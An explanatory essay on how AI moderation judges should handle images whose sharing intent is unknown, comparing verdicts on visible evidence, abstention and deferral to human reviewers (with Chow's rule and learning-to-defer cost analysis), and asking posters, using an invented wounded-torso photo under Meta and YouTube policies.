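# When an AI judge should abstain because the intent behind an image is unknown

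## What an AI judge cannot see in an image

An AI judge is a model that gives a verdict on content under a written policy. Many policies contain purpose exceptions, which allow otherwise banned content when someone shares it for a purpose the policy names, such as health education or news. Whether an exception applies to an image depends on the intent behind it, meaning what the person who made or shared it was trying to do. Often the image alone doesn't show this, and people who design AI judges disagree about what the judge should do then.

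### One picture, four verdicts

In an invented example, someone posts a photograph on Facebook. It shows a woman's bare torso, nipples visible, with a long open wound below the ribs that exposes muscle. The photograph shows no face or background and has no caption.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, puts still images of exposed muscle behind a warning screen and lets only adults open them, under its *Violent and Graphic Content* standard. Under its *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* standard, it removes photographs of visible female nipples unless a listed allowance applies, which depends on the story behind the photograph.

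If a surgeon posted the picture to show colleagues how such a wound heals, it would stay up behind its warning, because Meta allows nipples in a medical or health context, with a label. If a press photographer took it after a massacre, it would stay up for adults only, under Meta's allowance for nudity shared in the context of war crimes. If the photographer took it after a car crash, no listed allowance would clearly fit. Meta could then keep it up only as newsworthy, which under Meta's *Community Standards* requires weighing public interest against the risk of harm. Meta's *Our approach to newsworthy content* describes how the company allowed a video from Ukraine's defence ministry on these grounds, although it briefly showed a charred body.

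In another version the wound is silicone and the woman is a performance artist. Meta lets adults see real-world art that depicts nudity, but its examples are photographs of paintings and sculptures, so it is unclear whether a photograph of a live performer qualifies. In the last version a stranger found the picture and posted it to laugh at the victim. Meta removes "sadistic remarks", meaning commentary that takes pleasure in suffering, and no nudity allowance would cover this post either. The joke might be in the caption, where the judge can read it. It might also depend on the name and usual content of the page that posted the picture, which a judge that receives only the image file cannot see.

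### Where AI judges work

Platform moderation is the largest setting in which AI judges images. Meta (2026) announced in March that more advanced AI systems would take on more of its content enforcement, including "repetitive reviews of graphic content", while people would keep the most complex and high-impact decisions. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company had begun testing tools built on large language models for this work. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which summarises Financial Times reporting, says that language models have since replaced half of all human review requests at Meta, and that the company wants AI to handle nine in ten tasks for certain content types by the end of 2026.

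*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian that the company's moderation systems miss nuance and take down posts that should stay. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans and found 10 percent more violations. These accounts can both be true, because an average over all violating content, most of it probably spam, scams and other plain cases, can hide many errors on the few posts where the decision depends on the poster's purpose.

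Bluesky, a smaller social network, divides the work differently. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which an automated classifier assigns the labels for nudity and graphic media, and human moderators assign those for rudeness, intolerance and threats. The wounded torso would therefore go to the classifier. The researchers also tested general-purpose models on 1,000 random Bluesky posts. The best model reached an F1 score of 0.60, against 0.22 for Bluesky's own system. (F1 combines the share of harmful posts that a system finds with the share of its flags that are correct.) But the researchers set the correct answers by looking at the posts, so the score measures how well a model matches careful people who saw the same evidence, not whether a fact outside the post would have changed the answer.

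AI judges also filter what users send to chat models and what the models send back. A user might upload the torso and ask how to dress the wound. That user has the missing information and is still in the conversation, whereas someone who posted on Facebook may have logged off hours ago. Many filters are trained on a fixed list of harms and adapt poorly to a new written rule. Majumdar and colleagues found that Llama Guard, a specialised safety model, scored 0.14 on the random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built on, and that giving Llama Guard the full policy did not close the gap.

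The third workplace is the training and testing of other models, where a grader scores another model's response to the torso image. In training, that score shapes what the other model learns. Often there is no real poster, because a researcher wrote the scenario. Unless the researcher also wrote down a purpose, there is no intent for the grader to discover.

### How a purpose exception is built

Platform policies are long. By the count of Majumdar and colleagues, Meta's runs to about 26,000 words, some 21,000 of them on the details of enforcement. The exceptions inside them nevertheless follow a few patterns, which Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RuleSafe-VL*, extracted from the public policies of Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok to build a test for AI judges. A small rule for the torso has all the usual parts:

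- **A ban on what the image shows:** no open wounds and no nudity.
- **A condition about purpose:** images shared for medical teaching or news may stay.
- **A condition about audience:** images that stay go behind a warning screen, and only adults may open them.

The parts of a rule can connect in several ways. In an *override*, the purpose condition cancels the ban, as in the small rule above. In *gating*, the ban applies only if some condition holds. For example, a platform might ban pictures of violence only when people share them to mock or celebrate the violence. A *threshold* relation changes the point at which the platform removes content, so that content that would otherwise come down stays up with a label.

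The difference between an override, where a good purpose lifts a ban, and a gate, where the ban applies only to a bad purpose, matters most when nobody knows the purpose. Meta uses an override for nudity. It makes allowances where "such intent is clear", so an unexplained picture stays banned. YouTube's *Violent or graphic content policies* use a gate, prohibiting footage of road accidents or corpses that has "the intent to shock or disgust viewers". Although an unexplained picture does not break the literal wording of that rule, YouTube reads it less literally. The same policy prohibits footage of violent robberies that offers viewers no education or explanation, and YouTube may remove a video of crash injuries that it would only age-restrict inside a news report. So on both platforms, much of the burden of explaining an image falls on the person who posts it.

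Lu and colleagues also distinguish *decidable* cases from *underdetermined* ones. A case is decidable if the available evidence and the policy fix a single verdict, and underdetermined if a missing fact that matters under the policy could change the verdict. Let *e* be the evidence the judge has, *m* the facts it lacks, and *V*(*e*, *m*) the verdict the policy assigns when both are known. The case is decidable when *V*(*e*, *m*) is the same for every *m* compatible with *e*.

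A case can have one correct answer even when the poster's intent is unknown. If the torso were a man's, Meta's nudity standard would not apply, and Meta would put a warning screen on a still image of exposed muscle and limit it to adults whether a surgeon or a reporter posted it. A video of the same wound would be underdetermined again, because Meta removes such videos unless the context is medical, in which case it only restricts them.

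### Provenance, purpose and audience

For a purpose exception, the "context" of an image includes at least three things. *Provenance* is who made the image, when and where they made it, and how anyone has altered it since. *Purpose* is what the person who shares it wants to do with it. *Audience* is who will see it.

An image's provenance does not establish why someone is displaying it. Even if we had proof that a hospital photographer took the torso picture on a given day and that nobody has edited it, the account that now displays it might still exist to disgust people. Similarly, under YouTube's guidance on educational, documentary, scientific and artistic content, surgery footage with open wounds is more likely to stay up if the uploader explains the operation and why it is taking place. It is less likely to stay up if the title promises to "gross out" the viewer. Clips of nudity taken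 from documentaries and covered with vulgar text are also less likely to stay up, despite their documentary origin.

Knowing an image's purpose does not tell a judge who will see it. A nurse may post the torso for teaching on a page that schoolchildren follow, and YouTube may age-restrict a video even after granting it an exception. Lu and colleagues therefore vary purpose and audience separately in their test, so one picture can have a medical purpose and either a general or a child-oriented audience. Knowing the audience does not tell a judge where the image came from, either. A closed group of surgeons can receive a generated image, or a photograph that the patient never agreed to share.

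Sometimes where an image came from determines whether it is allowed, regardless of why someone uploaded it. YouTube warns that it may refuse an exception for footage filmed by the perpetrator of a deadly attack, whatever explanation comes with it. A judge that knew only that the uploader was a historian would still need to know who filmed the footage.

### Three sources of doubt

A judge that hesitates over the image of the torso may lack a fact about the case. This is an *evidence gap*, and a caption, a link to the news story, or a statement from the surgeon can close it.

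The performance artist case is different because more information about the event would not settle it. Even if the judge knew everything about her, including the date and the gallery, it would still have to decide whether a photograph of a live performer counts as "real world art". The problem is a *policy gap*, a fault in the rule itself that only the people who write the policy can fix.

The right decision can also be in doubt when the record is full and the rule is clear, if the rule requires weighing considerations that people weigh differently. Two reviewers may agree that the car-crash picture is news and agree on how much harm it could do the family, yet disagree about which matters more. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, had a similar disagreement in *Video after Nigeria church attack* (2023). It was unanimous about the footage without its hashtags but divided once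 it considered them. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of moderators' disputes on Reddit, treats such disagreement as often inherent rather than accidental. A platform can give the judge an answer by imposing a ranking of values, but people will still disagree.

More context helps only with the evidence gap. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) came close to testing this directly. People rated the toxicity of online comments, and the study measured each rater's uncertainty separately from the disagreement between raters. Added context cut raters' own uncertainty by 25.7 percent in the most ambiguous tenth of the comments. When every comment had added context, disagreement between raters rose by 3.54 percent. Guidelines that came out of deliberation lowered disagreement by 11.2 percent in the most disputed tenth. The rise is small and the study used comments rather than photographs, so it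 is suggestive at most. It also puts unclear instructions and clashing perspectives into one category, which makes it less useful for an AI judge, because a policy team can fix unclear instructions with a sentence.

The sources are easier to define than to tell apart using a model's output. *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) tested five copies of one model on 1,000 items from a hate-speech collection, with prompts that stressed different concerns such as harm, free expression or the law. The researchers treated similar reasons with different verdicts as a possible sign of a clash of values. Their signal, which combines similarity of reasons with agreement on verdicts, had a correlation of 0.41 with disagreement among human annotators. It can help choose which cases people should review, but the researchers do not claim that it identifies the cause of a dispute. A model's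 stated confidence is a worse guide. According to *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), it can even rise as human disagreement rises, so a judge may report the most confidence on satire or reclaimed slurs, where people are most divided.

### Deciding, abstaining, deferring and asking

A judge *decides* when it returns a verdict and *abstains* when it returns none. Research on chat models uses "abstain" more broadly. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query and includes cautious answers with a disclaimer among the ways of expressing it. The narrower sense is better for a judge, because a platform that acts on "probably violating, but I am not certain" still takes the picture down. Similarly, a filter that blocks every image it is unsure about is deciding against the user, not abstaining.

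To *defer* is to abstain and pass the case to a person or to another judge. Deferring adds no facts to the case, so a human reviewer who sees the torso picture without a caption has no more information than the model had, unless the reviewer can look further. To *ask* is to put a *clarifying question* to the user or poster, meaning one whose answer could change the verdict. For the torso picture, "Is this from a medical procedure, and are you sharing it to explain the treatment?" is a clarifying question, but "Which camera did you use?" is not, because the answer wouldn't change the verdict under any of the rules above.

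Someone has to decide whether the image is visible or hidden while the judge waits for a reviewer or a reply.

There are four views on what the judge should do when the available evidence doesn't settle a case. The first is that it should decide based on what is visible in the post and leave hidden intentions out of the verdict. The second is that it should withhold the verdict and defer to a person. The third is that it should ask for the missing fact before deciding. The fourth is that it should choose a response that is acceptable whatever the intent was, such as a warning screen with an age limit.

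## The case for judging only what is visible

An AI judge that decides on visible evidence may still read the caption. For example, if a picture shows a bare torso with a wound, the judge can use a caption explaining that the wound is from an operation. It still returns a verdict if there is no caption.

### Why a judge should not guess

The main argument for this view is that a guess about intent adds a fact to the case that nobody supplied. For example, a judge that takes the torso picture for surgical documentation has assumed that a surgeon was involved. A later reviewer has only the same picture, so they can check a reason like "visible nipple, no caption" by looking, but can only guess again about intent.

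Verdicts of this kind are also consistent. In the Bluesky experiments of Majumdar and colleagues, 95 to 96 percent of a model's verdicts stayed the same when the researchers changed how much of the policy they put in the prompt. They also asked models to cite the policy passages behind their verdicts. Two models' citations matched more closely when their verdicts agreed (a rank correlation of 0.82) than when they differed (0.58), so a reviewer can start with the citations when examining a disagreement. But consistent verdicts can still be wrong. When two of the researchers assessed which model had made the better decision in each dispute, they often disagreed (a kappa of 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

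People who build moderation systems have gone further and removed intent from the rules. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to label text under any policy a user gives it. The training policies contradicted one another, so the same post broke one policy and complied with another, and the model could succeed only by reading the policy it was given. This works only if each policy gives one right answer per post, so the researchers left out criteria that required "inferring the intentions of authors". To test the wording, they had a language model rephrase each draft policy, used a labelling system to apply both versions to the same posts, and revised the draft until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 score above 0.9. This is a good way to find vague phrases, but it measures how well one labelling system agrees with itself, which is weaker evidence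 that independent people would agree.

The finished model scored 0.91 on hate speech, against 0.87 for the much larger GPT-4o, but only 0.73 on harassment. The researchers don't know whether the data or the subject itself caused the lower score. One would expect a rule that ignores intent to work less well on harassment, since friends can insult each other as a joke.

Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that large platforms already treat human reviewers this way. Frontline reviewers are mostly not allowed to use discretion, and policy teams give them black-and-white rules so that thousands of people reach the same answer. Judging by what is visible is therefore an established practice, not just a workaround for weak models.

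Judging only what is visible is also faster, since waiting for a poster to explain a picture could take hours. A check that runs before a post appears has to be very fast, and one that runs afterwards lets harmful content circulate in the meantime. However, a platform can hide the picture while it waits for an explanation, so it can act at once without reaching a final verdict.

A judge can decide some cases without knowing the intent, because no purpose would change the verdict. Meta bans photographs and videos of non-sexual child abuse "regardless of sharing intent", and YouTube lists decapitation among the things that added context may not excuse. The verdict may still depend on where the image came from. Meta exempts child abuse imagery that comes from art, cartoons, films or video games, so a judge looking at a realistic still may need to know whether it comes from a film.

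### The instructions in FVH-Bench

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) follow this view closely in the judging instructions for *FVH-Bench*. They studied what they call functional visual harm, which is harm that comes from what an image helps people do, whether or not it looks shocking. One example is a laboratory certificate that declares unsafe water fit to drink. They collected such images from 11 image generators and tested whether safety detectors could recognise them.

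For some of these detectors, the researchers wrote a general policy covering ten areas of risk, from violence to forged credentials. The judge must rely on visible content and context and must not "invent intent, provenance, authenticity, or missing facts." An image violates the policy if visible evidence supports at least one prohibited category, and otherwise it passes. Neutral reporting and legitimate education are allowed, but an educational framing does not automatically excuse an image. The researchers add that a lack of evidence does not certify an image as authentic or as safe for every use.

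### Separate conditions and benign exceptions

Zhu and colleagues compared a single judgment under that policy with a workflow that breaks the question into parts. The workflow has its own criteria for five harmful functions: helping someone carry out a harmful act, fabricating evidence, simulating an interface or conversation, borrowing the authority of an institution or expert, and promoting something harmful. Each function has three necessary conditions and a benign exception. For fabricated evidence they are:

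- **A claim that could serve as evidence:** the image presents a record, credential, transaction or similar claim.
- **Visible signs that the claim is misleading:** for example, fields that conflict or values that are impossible. An official look is not enough.
- **Usable form:** the claim has enough structure to work as proof.
- **Benign exception:** a clear marking as a specimen, fiction or training material stops the image from working as real evidence.

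The water certificate meets all three conditions because it marks results as passing even though the measurements exceed the limits printed beside them. The judge needs no information about who made it or why.

One model call first assesses every condition and exception for all five functions. The image is unsafe if at least one function meets its three conditions and its exception does not apply. An unsafe finding ends the process. If the image seems safe, a second call looks for evidence the first missed, and a further call checks any new finding. The workflow can repeat this review once. It used an average of 1.57 calls per image.

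The researchers tested the detectors on 500 images that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful and on 200 harmless ones. Working from the image alone, existing safety detectors flagged between 1.6 and 44 percent of the harmful images. In a single call under the general policy, Qwen3-VL, a small open model, flagged 49.8 percent and GPT-5.4 flagged 62.6 percent. The workflow raised these figures to 80.4 and 90.8 percent. Neither approach flagged any of the harmless images.

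This is good evidence that a judge can find a lot of harm without knowing anything about the maker. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from separating the conditions, because the workflow also checks images it first judged safe a second and third time, and the single call does not.

We can also learn little from the results about purpose exceptions. The harmless images were ordinary ones, such as guides, notices and interfaces, which the researchers had checked for harmful content. None was an image that looks harmful but serves a good purpose, such as a forged certificate in a lesson on spotting fraud. Reviewers had confirmed that the harmful images were harmful, so the test leaves out images whose harm depends on a fact that isn't visible. The torso picture is one of these, because its details are consistent with each other and with every story about its origin.

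In the same test, Llama Guard 4 detected 14.6 percent of the harmful images when it was given only the image, and 43 percent when it was also given the prompt that produced it. The prompt is close to a statement of what the requester wanted. A filter attached to an image generator has access to the prompt, but a platform that receives the finished image usually does not.

### The burden on the poster

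If the judge may not guess an image's purpose, someone else has to supply it. The poster is the obvious candidate because they know why they are sharing the picture and can write a caption in a few seconds.

Meta has stated this burden most explicitly for hate speech, not for nudity. An earlier version of its rules on hateful language said that its policies "require people to clearly indicate their intent". The current version, *Hateful conduct*, is softer. It allows people to quote slurs to condemn them, or to use slurs about themselves, when their intention is clear, and adds, "Where intention is unclear, we may remove content."

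The current nudity rule also requires clear intent but doesn't specify who has to make it clear. Sometimes the picture alone is enough. Meta allows images of breastfeeding and mastectomy scars, for example, and a judge can often recognise both without a caption. In these cases, the question of purpose becomes, in effect, a question of what is visible. The torso has a wound below the ribs but no such marker. Meta says it removes sexual imagery by default to prevent the sharing of non-consensual or underage content. A caption stating a good purpose doesn't address that concern, because it can't show that the person in the picture consented.

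YouTube has a more detailed version of the burden, and it expanded the criteria in December 2025, according to *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions* (Naidu, 2025). Reviewers first check whether a video breaks a rule. If it does, they look at what context the uploader has provided and where it is. Context in comments, tags or the channel description may not count, because viewers don't always see it. For the riskiest content, including graphic violence, the context must be in the video or audio itself, since other websites may embed the video without its title.

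These requirements make more sense if the explanation is for viewers and not just evidence of what the uploader was thinking. YouTube's stated reason is that context may make violent or graphic content less harmful to viewers. A film-maker who stages a fatal injury is therefore less likely to get an exception if an average viewer couldn't tell it was staged, even if the purpose was artistic. The best argument for judging what is visible may be that a judge has much less need to know anyone's intent if the policy defines its exceptions by what viewers see.

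The burden works badly when the judge overlooks the explanation, as when Instagram's automated system removed a breast cancer awareness post whose text stated its purpose. It also works badly when people have no reason to explain themselves. Members of a community who use a reclaimed slur among themselves don't normally explain it. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight AI systems on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. Members of the affected communities had labelled each use as reclaimed or derogatory. No system reliably agreed with the communities, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed the systems' explanations more than their decisions.

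Part of that gap may come from the set-up. The annotators answered on the assumption that the author belonged to the community, while the basic prompt gave the models only a definition of the task. But a judge of visible evidence faces the same difficulty in practice, since a post's meaning may depend on who is speaking, and the words alone may not reveal who that is.

### Two defaults for a picture without a caption

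The objection to judging only what is visible is that the judge must still decide what to do when nothing shows the poster's purpose. It can allow the image because no violation is visible, or remove it because no excuse is visible. Both rules avoid guessing about the individual poster, but they also fix in advance how the judge treats people whose purpose nobody knows.

Suppose the torso picture arrives without a caption. The general policy in FVH-Bench prohibits explicit sexual content and depictions of graphic violence. The picture shows nudity and a wound, but no sex or attack, so a judge that may not assume an attack could reasonably allow it. A judge applying Meta's nudity rule would remove it, also without assuming anything, because it shows a female nipple and no sign that an allowance applies.

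This table compares the two defaults with the verdict Meta's rules would give if the judge knew the story. Wherever the picture stays up, Meta's warning screen covers it.

| The untold story | Verdict if the judge knew it | "No visible violation, so allow" | "No visible excuse, so remove" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surgeon is teaching colleagues | Keep | Correct | Wrongly removed |
| A reporter is documenting a massacre | Keep | Correct | Wrongly removed |
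| A photographer took it after a car crash | Remove, unless newsworthy | Wrongly kept, unless newsworthy | Correct, unless newsworthy |
| A stranger is mocking the victim | Remove | Wrongly kept | Correct |

Which default does less harm depends on who tends to post such pictures. Let *p* be the share of unexplained pictures that have a qualifying purpose, *a* the harm of removing one of those, and *b* the harm of keeping one without such a purpose. The average harm per picture is *pa* if the platform removes them all and (1 − *p*)*b* if it keeps them all, so removal is the better default when *p* is less than *b*/(*a* + *b*). If wrongly keeping a picture is three times as bad as wrongly removing one, the platform should remove unexplained pictures unless more than three-quarters of them have a qualifying purpose. Whoever chooses the default is therefore still estimating intent, but for posters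 as a group rather than for one poster.

In policy forum minutes from June 2023, Meta (2023) compared two rules for graphic videos of human rights abuses. One was to remove them by default and allow some as newsworthy when additional context supported it. The other was to allow videos of dismemberment, visible innards and charred bodies with a warning label when people shared them to raise awareness. Meta recommended removal by default, which was already its practice and is still its rule.

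Defenders of visible evidence can accept all this and reply that a known default is at least predictable. A policy team makes the estimate once, in public, where people can criticise it and plan around it. If a model guesses afresh for each picture, nobody can predict its guess. A surgeon who knows that Meta removes unexplained nudity can add a sentence about the operation before posting.

This reply is strong when posters know the rule and can meet it. Predictability is less helpful to someone who shares a war photograph that reached them without any details, and it doesn't help the patient in the picture, who may not know that anyone has posted it. It also helps a stranger who wants to mock the victim, because he can read the same rule and write a medical caption. Most importantly, predictability doesn't favour either default, because a platform that always keeps unexplained pictures is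 as predictable as one that always removes them. The choice between the two still depends on the estimate of who posts such pictures and on the harm of each mistake.

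## The case for withholding a verdict and sending the case to a person

Both defaults produce verdicts on unexplained pictures, and both misjudge some of the people who post them. An AI judge can avoid this by abstaining and passing the picture to a person when the evidence leaves too much doubt. Engineers have studied abstention for decades under the name *selective prediction*, in which a model answers only the cases it is likely enough to get right.

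*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, says that abstaining should carry a larger penalty than a correct answer and a smaller one than a wrong answer. If the penalty for abstaining were larger than the penalty for a mistake, the model should always answer. If there were no penalty for abstaining, the model would have no reason to answer if it had any doubt.

### Chow's rule and the price of a review

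The standard rule comes from the engineer C. K. Chow. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for rejecting a case, or declining to classify it, and relates the error rate to the rejection rate. In its simplest form, the rule assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer, *c* to a rejection and 0 to a correct answer. If a model has a 90 percent chance of being right, answering has an expected penalty of 0.1, so the model should answer only if *c* is larger than that.

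With two possible answers, this gives two thresholds. In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the model answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 1 − *c*, answers "no" if it is below *c*, and rejects the case otherwise. If *c* is 0.2, the model rejects everything between 20 and 80 percent. The exact probability doesn't matter outside that range, because 88 percent and 96 percent both lead to "yes".

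In moderation the two kinds of mistake rarely cost the same. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, gives thresholds for that situation. Suppose a wrong removal costs 10, wrongly leaving a post up costs 20, and a review costs 3. Suppose also that the reviewer always finds the right answer. If *v* is the chance that the post violates the policy, the expected costs are:

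- **Remove:** 10(1 − *v*)
- **Leave up:** 20*v*
- **Send to a reviewer:** 3

Leaving the post up has a lower expected loss than a review when 20*v* is less than 3, which means *v* is below 0.15. Removing it has a lower expected loss than a review when 10(1 − *v*) is less than 3, which means *v* is above 0.70. The judge should defer when *v* is between 0.15 and 0.70.

All of this assumes the reviewer can find the right answer. A reviewer who sees only the picture the judge saw, and reads it equally well, can do no better than choose the verdict with the lower expected harm. The platform then pays for the review, and the expected harm from a mistake remains.

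| Chance of violation | Remove | Leave up | Informed reviewer | Reviewer with only the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.30 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 18 | 3 | 4 |

At a probability of 0.30, sending the case to an informed reviewer gives a loss of 3, compared with 6 for the best automatic verdict and 9 for an uninformed reviewer. An uninformed reviewer does no better than the best automatic verdict at any probability, including those not in the table.

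Under Hu's formulas, the judge should never defer, even to an informed reviewer, if a review costs more than the product of the two error costs divided by their sum. Here that limit is 200/30, or about 6.7. It equals the expected cost of the judge's own verdict in the worst case, a one-in-three chance of violation, where removing the post and leaving it up are equally costly.

Chow's rule also needs a good estimate of *v*. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) reports that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. Such errors are a serious problem for the torso picture, because its chance of violating the policy depends on who tends to post such pictures, which the judge can't learn from the image.

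However, a bad estimate matters less when the judge can defer. A judge that must decide should remove the post if *v* is above one-third and leave it up otherwise, so estimates of 0.30 and 0.40 give opposite verdicts. A judge that can defer sends both cases to the reviewer, because the estimate only has to place *v* somewhere between 0.15 and 0.70. A platform can plausibly do that for an unexplained picture.

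### How much the reviewer has to know

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every rejection, no matter who takes the case next. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced this fixed penalty with the loss that the next decision-maker is likely to cause. They called this *learning to defer* and showed that Chow-style rejection is the special case in which the human's expected loss is the same on every example.

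Their example is a model that detects melanoma but is bad at recognising the non-pigmented kind. If the penalty for abstaining is fixed, the model should pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer even when it is uncertain. Similarly, if reviewers treat one group's posts more harshly than the model does, sending them more of those posts makes the system less fair.

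Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that a model should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer, assuming all mistakes are equally bad and a review carries no penalty. They train a classifier with one extra output, "defer". Each training example contains the correct answer and the expert's answer. Training always rewards the correct answer, and also rewards "defer" when the expert was right. The model has no access to the expert's private information, but it learns from past decisions which kinds of case the expert handles well.

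Most real reviewers fall between the two in the table. Suppose a reviewer can find the missing fact in a share *q* of cases, perhaps by opening the poster's page or following a link, and otherwise knows only what the judge knew. At a 0.30 chance of violation, the expected loss from deferring is 3 + 6(1 − *q*), which is lower than the 6 for leaving the post up only if *q* is above one-half. At a chance of one-third, where a review helps most, *q* must still be above 0.45. With these losses, a review queue for unexplained pictures is worth running only if reviewers can find the explanation about half the time.

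A reviewer who sees only the picture can still help in other ways, such as noticing the edge of a silicone wound that the model missed, or recognising a policy gap and asking the policy team to settle it. Neither ability helps the reviewer work out why an anonymous account posted a torso. Human review did not save the account of a father whom Google had flagged over photographs he took for his son's doctor.

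A platform can also decide what to show the reviewer. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) study systems that choose both the expert and the extra information the expert receives. The system must choose before it has access to that information. For a given expert, a source is worth buying if and only if it is expected to reduce the loss by more than its fee.

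Suppose a reviewer with only the picture and its caption field can settle 20 percent of cases like the torso, and that including the account's history raises this to 80 percent but adds 1 to the expected loss. At the 0.30 chance of violation, a review without the history has an expected loss of 3 + 4.8 = 7.8, which is worse than leaving the post up. A review with the history has an expected loss of 4 + 1.2 = 5.2, which is better than leaving it up. Whether to defer can therefore depend on what the platform attaches to the case. Montreuil and colleagues tested their method on checking claims with retrieved passages and on acquiring sensitive data about a case, so there is no direct evidence yet that it works for images.

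All these training methods need examples with known correct answers, which are hard to get when the missing fact is intent. If the "correct" answer for each old case is the verdict of another reviewer who saw the same picture, a reviewer will look like an expert whenever both made the same assumption, and the model will learn to defer to reviewers whose guesses match.

### What a guarantee of human agreement covers

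*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) offers the most rigorous version of abstention for AI judges. Each judge reads two responses to a request and picks the better one. The user sets a target, such as 85 percent agreement with people, and the judge abstains often enough to meet it.

The first part is a measure of confidence. Jung and colleagues found that AI judges were overconfident both in the probability they gave to their chosen answer and in the confidence they stated when asked. The researchers therefore had the model imitate several annotators. In one set-up, they prompted it five times, each time showing it five past choices by a different person and asking it to predict that person's verdict on the new case. The average of the five predictions gives the verdict and the confidence, so confidence is low when the imitated annotators disagree.

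With GPT-4-turbo as the judge on one set of comparisons, this cut the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from 0.217 to 0.095. It also improved much weaker models.

The second part sets the threshold. Jung and colleagues take a few hundred cases that people have labelled, usually 500. They start with a high threshold, such as 0.999, and count how often the judge disagrees with the human label on the cases it would answer. Since a small sample can show low disagreement by chance, they compute an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement. They lower the threshold step by step and stop at the last value that keeps this upper limit within the target.

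The resulting guarantee has two probabilities in it. If α is the tolerated rate of disagreement and δ the tolerated chance that the calibration sample was misleading, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

P(judge agrees with the human label | judge gives a verdict) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee depends on the calibration cases being a random sample of the cases the judge will see later. It holds on average over the cases the judge answers, so agreement can be below 85 percent on some kinds of cases.

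To save money, the researchers start with a small model and pass a case to a stronger one only if the small one isn't confident enough. If the strongest model isn't confident either, the system abstains. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chat models, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78 percent of the time when it judged every comparison. With a target of 85 percent agreement, the system met the target in 91 percent of 1,000 random trials and gave a verdict on 63.2 percent of the comparisons. It also worked when the calibration and test cases came from different chat models, although at a 90 percent target it then judged only 31.8 percent of cases.

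The judge tended to abstain on cases that people also found harder. On average, 81.5 percent of annotators chose the majority answer where the judge abstained, compared with 90.2 percent where it answered. This is the right pattern for grading chat responses, because the annotators can read everything that matters.

For an uncaptioned picture of a torso, agreement among annotators is much weaker evidence that a verdict is correct. Suppose five annotators look at 100 such pictures and all five mark every picture as violating, because they see nothing that would excuse it. A judge that imitates them will be very confident and will agree with them every time. But if surgeons posted 40 of the pictures to teach colleagues, the policy allows those 40, so the judge is wrong on 40 of the 100 pictures even though it meets any target for agreement with the annotators.

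The annotators' label depends only on the available evidence *e*, but the correct verdict *V*(*e*, *m*) also depends on the missing facts *m*. The guarantee limits how often the judge disagrees with the label, but not how often the label is wrong. Annotators who lack the context may all agree only because they share an assumption about the poster. In these cases, the confidence measure can even be higher when the label is less reliable, because it falls when annotators argue about the image's purpose and rises when none of them thinks to question it.

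Passing the case up the cascade to a stronger model doesn't help either, because that model receives the same picture and, like the uninformed reviewer in the table, doesn't know the intent behind it.

The calibration method could still be useful if the labels came from people who knew the story behind each picture. The 40 surgical pictures would then count as errors. Since they look just like the other 60, no threshold could separate them, and the judge would have to abstain on the whole group to meet a strict target. But the platform would need to calibrate on this group separately, because if it made up only one percent of a mixed sample, a judge could get every picture in it wrong and still reach 90 percent agreement.

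### Telling missing evidence from an unclear rule

A single confidence score can't tell a platform whether the judge lacks a fact or the policy lacks an answer. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, had moderation models report the difference. For each category of content, the model must return one of four codes:

- **0:** no, the content does not belong to the category.
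- **1:** yes, it does.
- **2:** inconclusive evidence, for example because the context is missing or a frame is ambiguous.
- **3:** inconclusive definition, because the guidelines conflict or don't cover the case.

The researchers propose sending cases with code 2 to senior reviewers and using cases with code 3 to update the policy or retrain the model.

A second, much simpler model, the *meta-model*, then estimates how likely the first model's answer is to be correct. It is a ridge regression, which adds up weighted inputs and penalises large weights. Its inputs are the first model's probabilities for the possible codes, its stated confidence, and whether it chose code 2 or 3. The system accepts the answer if the estimate reaches a threshold, and otherwise sends the case to a person. The researchers also tried having the first model reason step by step before answering, but this raised its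 confidence without making that confidence more accurate.

They tested nine models released in 2025 or earlier on two collections. One has 1,680 English texts covering hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The other has 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, covering death, injury and military conflict; drugs, alcohol and tobacco; and content for children. They compared the meta-model with single signals such as the gap between the two most probable codes.

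On the texts, the meta-model was clearly better at predicting errors. For GPT-4o-mini, its macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, was 82 percent, against 65 percent for the best single signal. The meta-model did less well on the videos. It raised the score for GPT-4o-mini only from 71 to 74 percent, and it did worse than the best single signal for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

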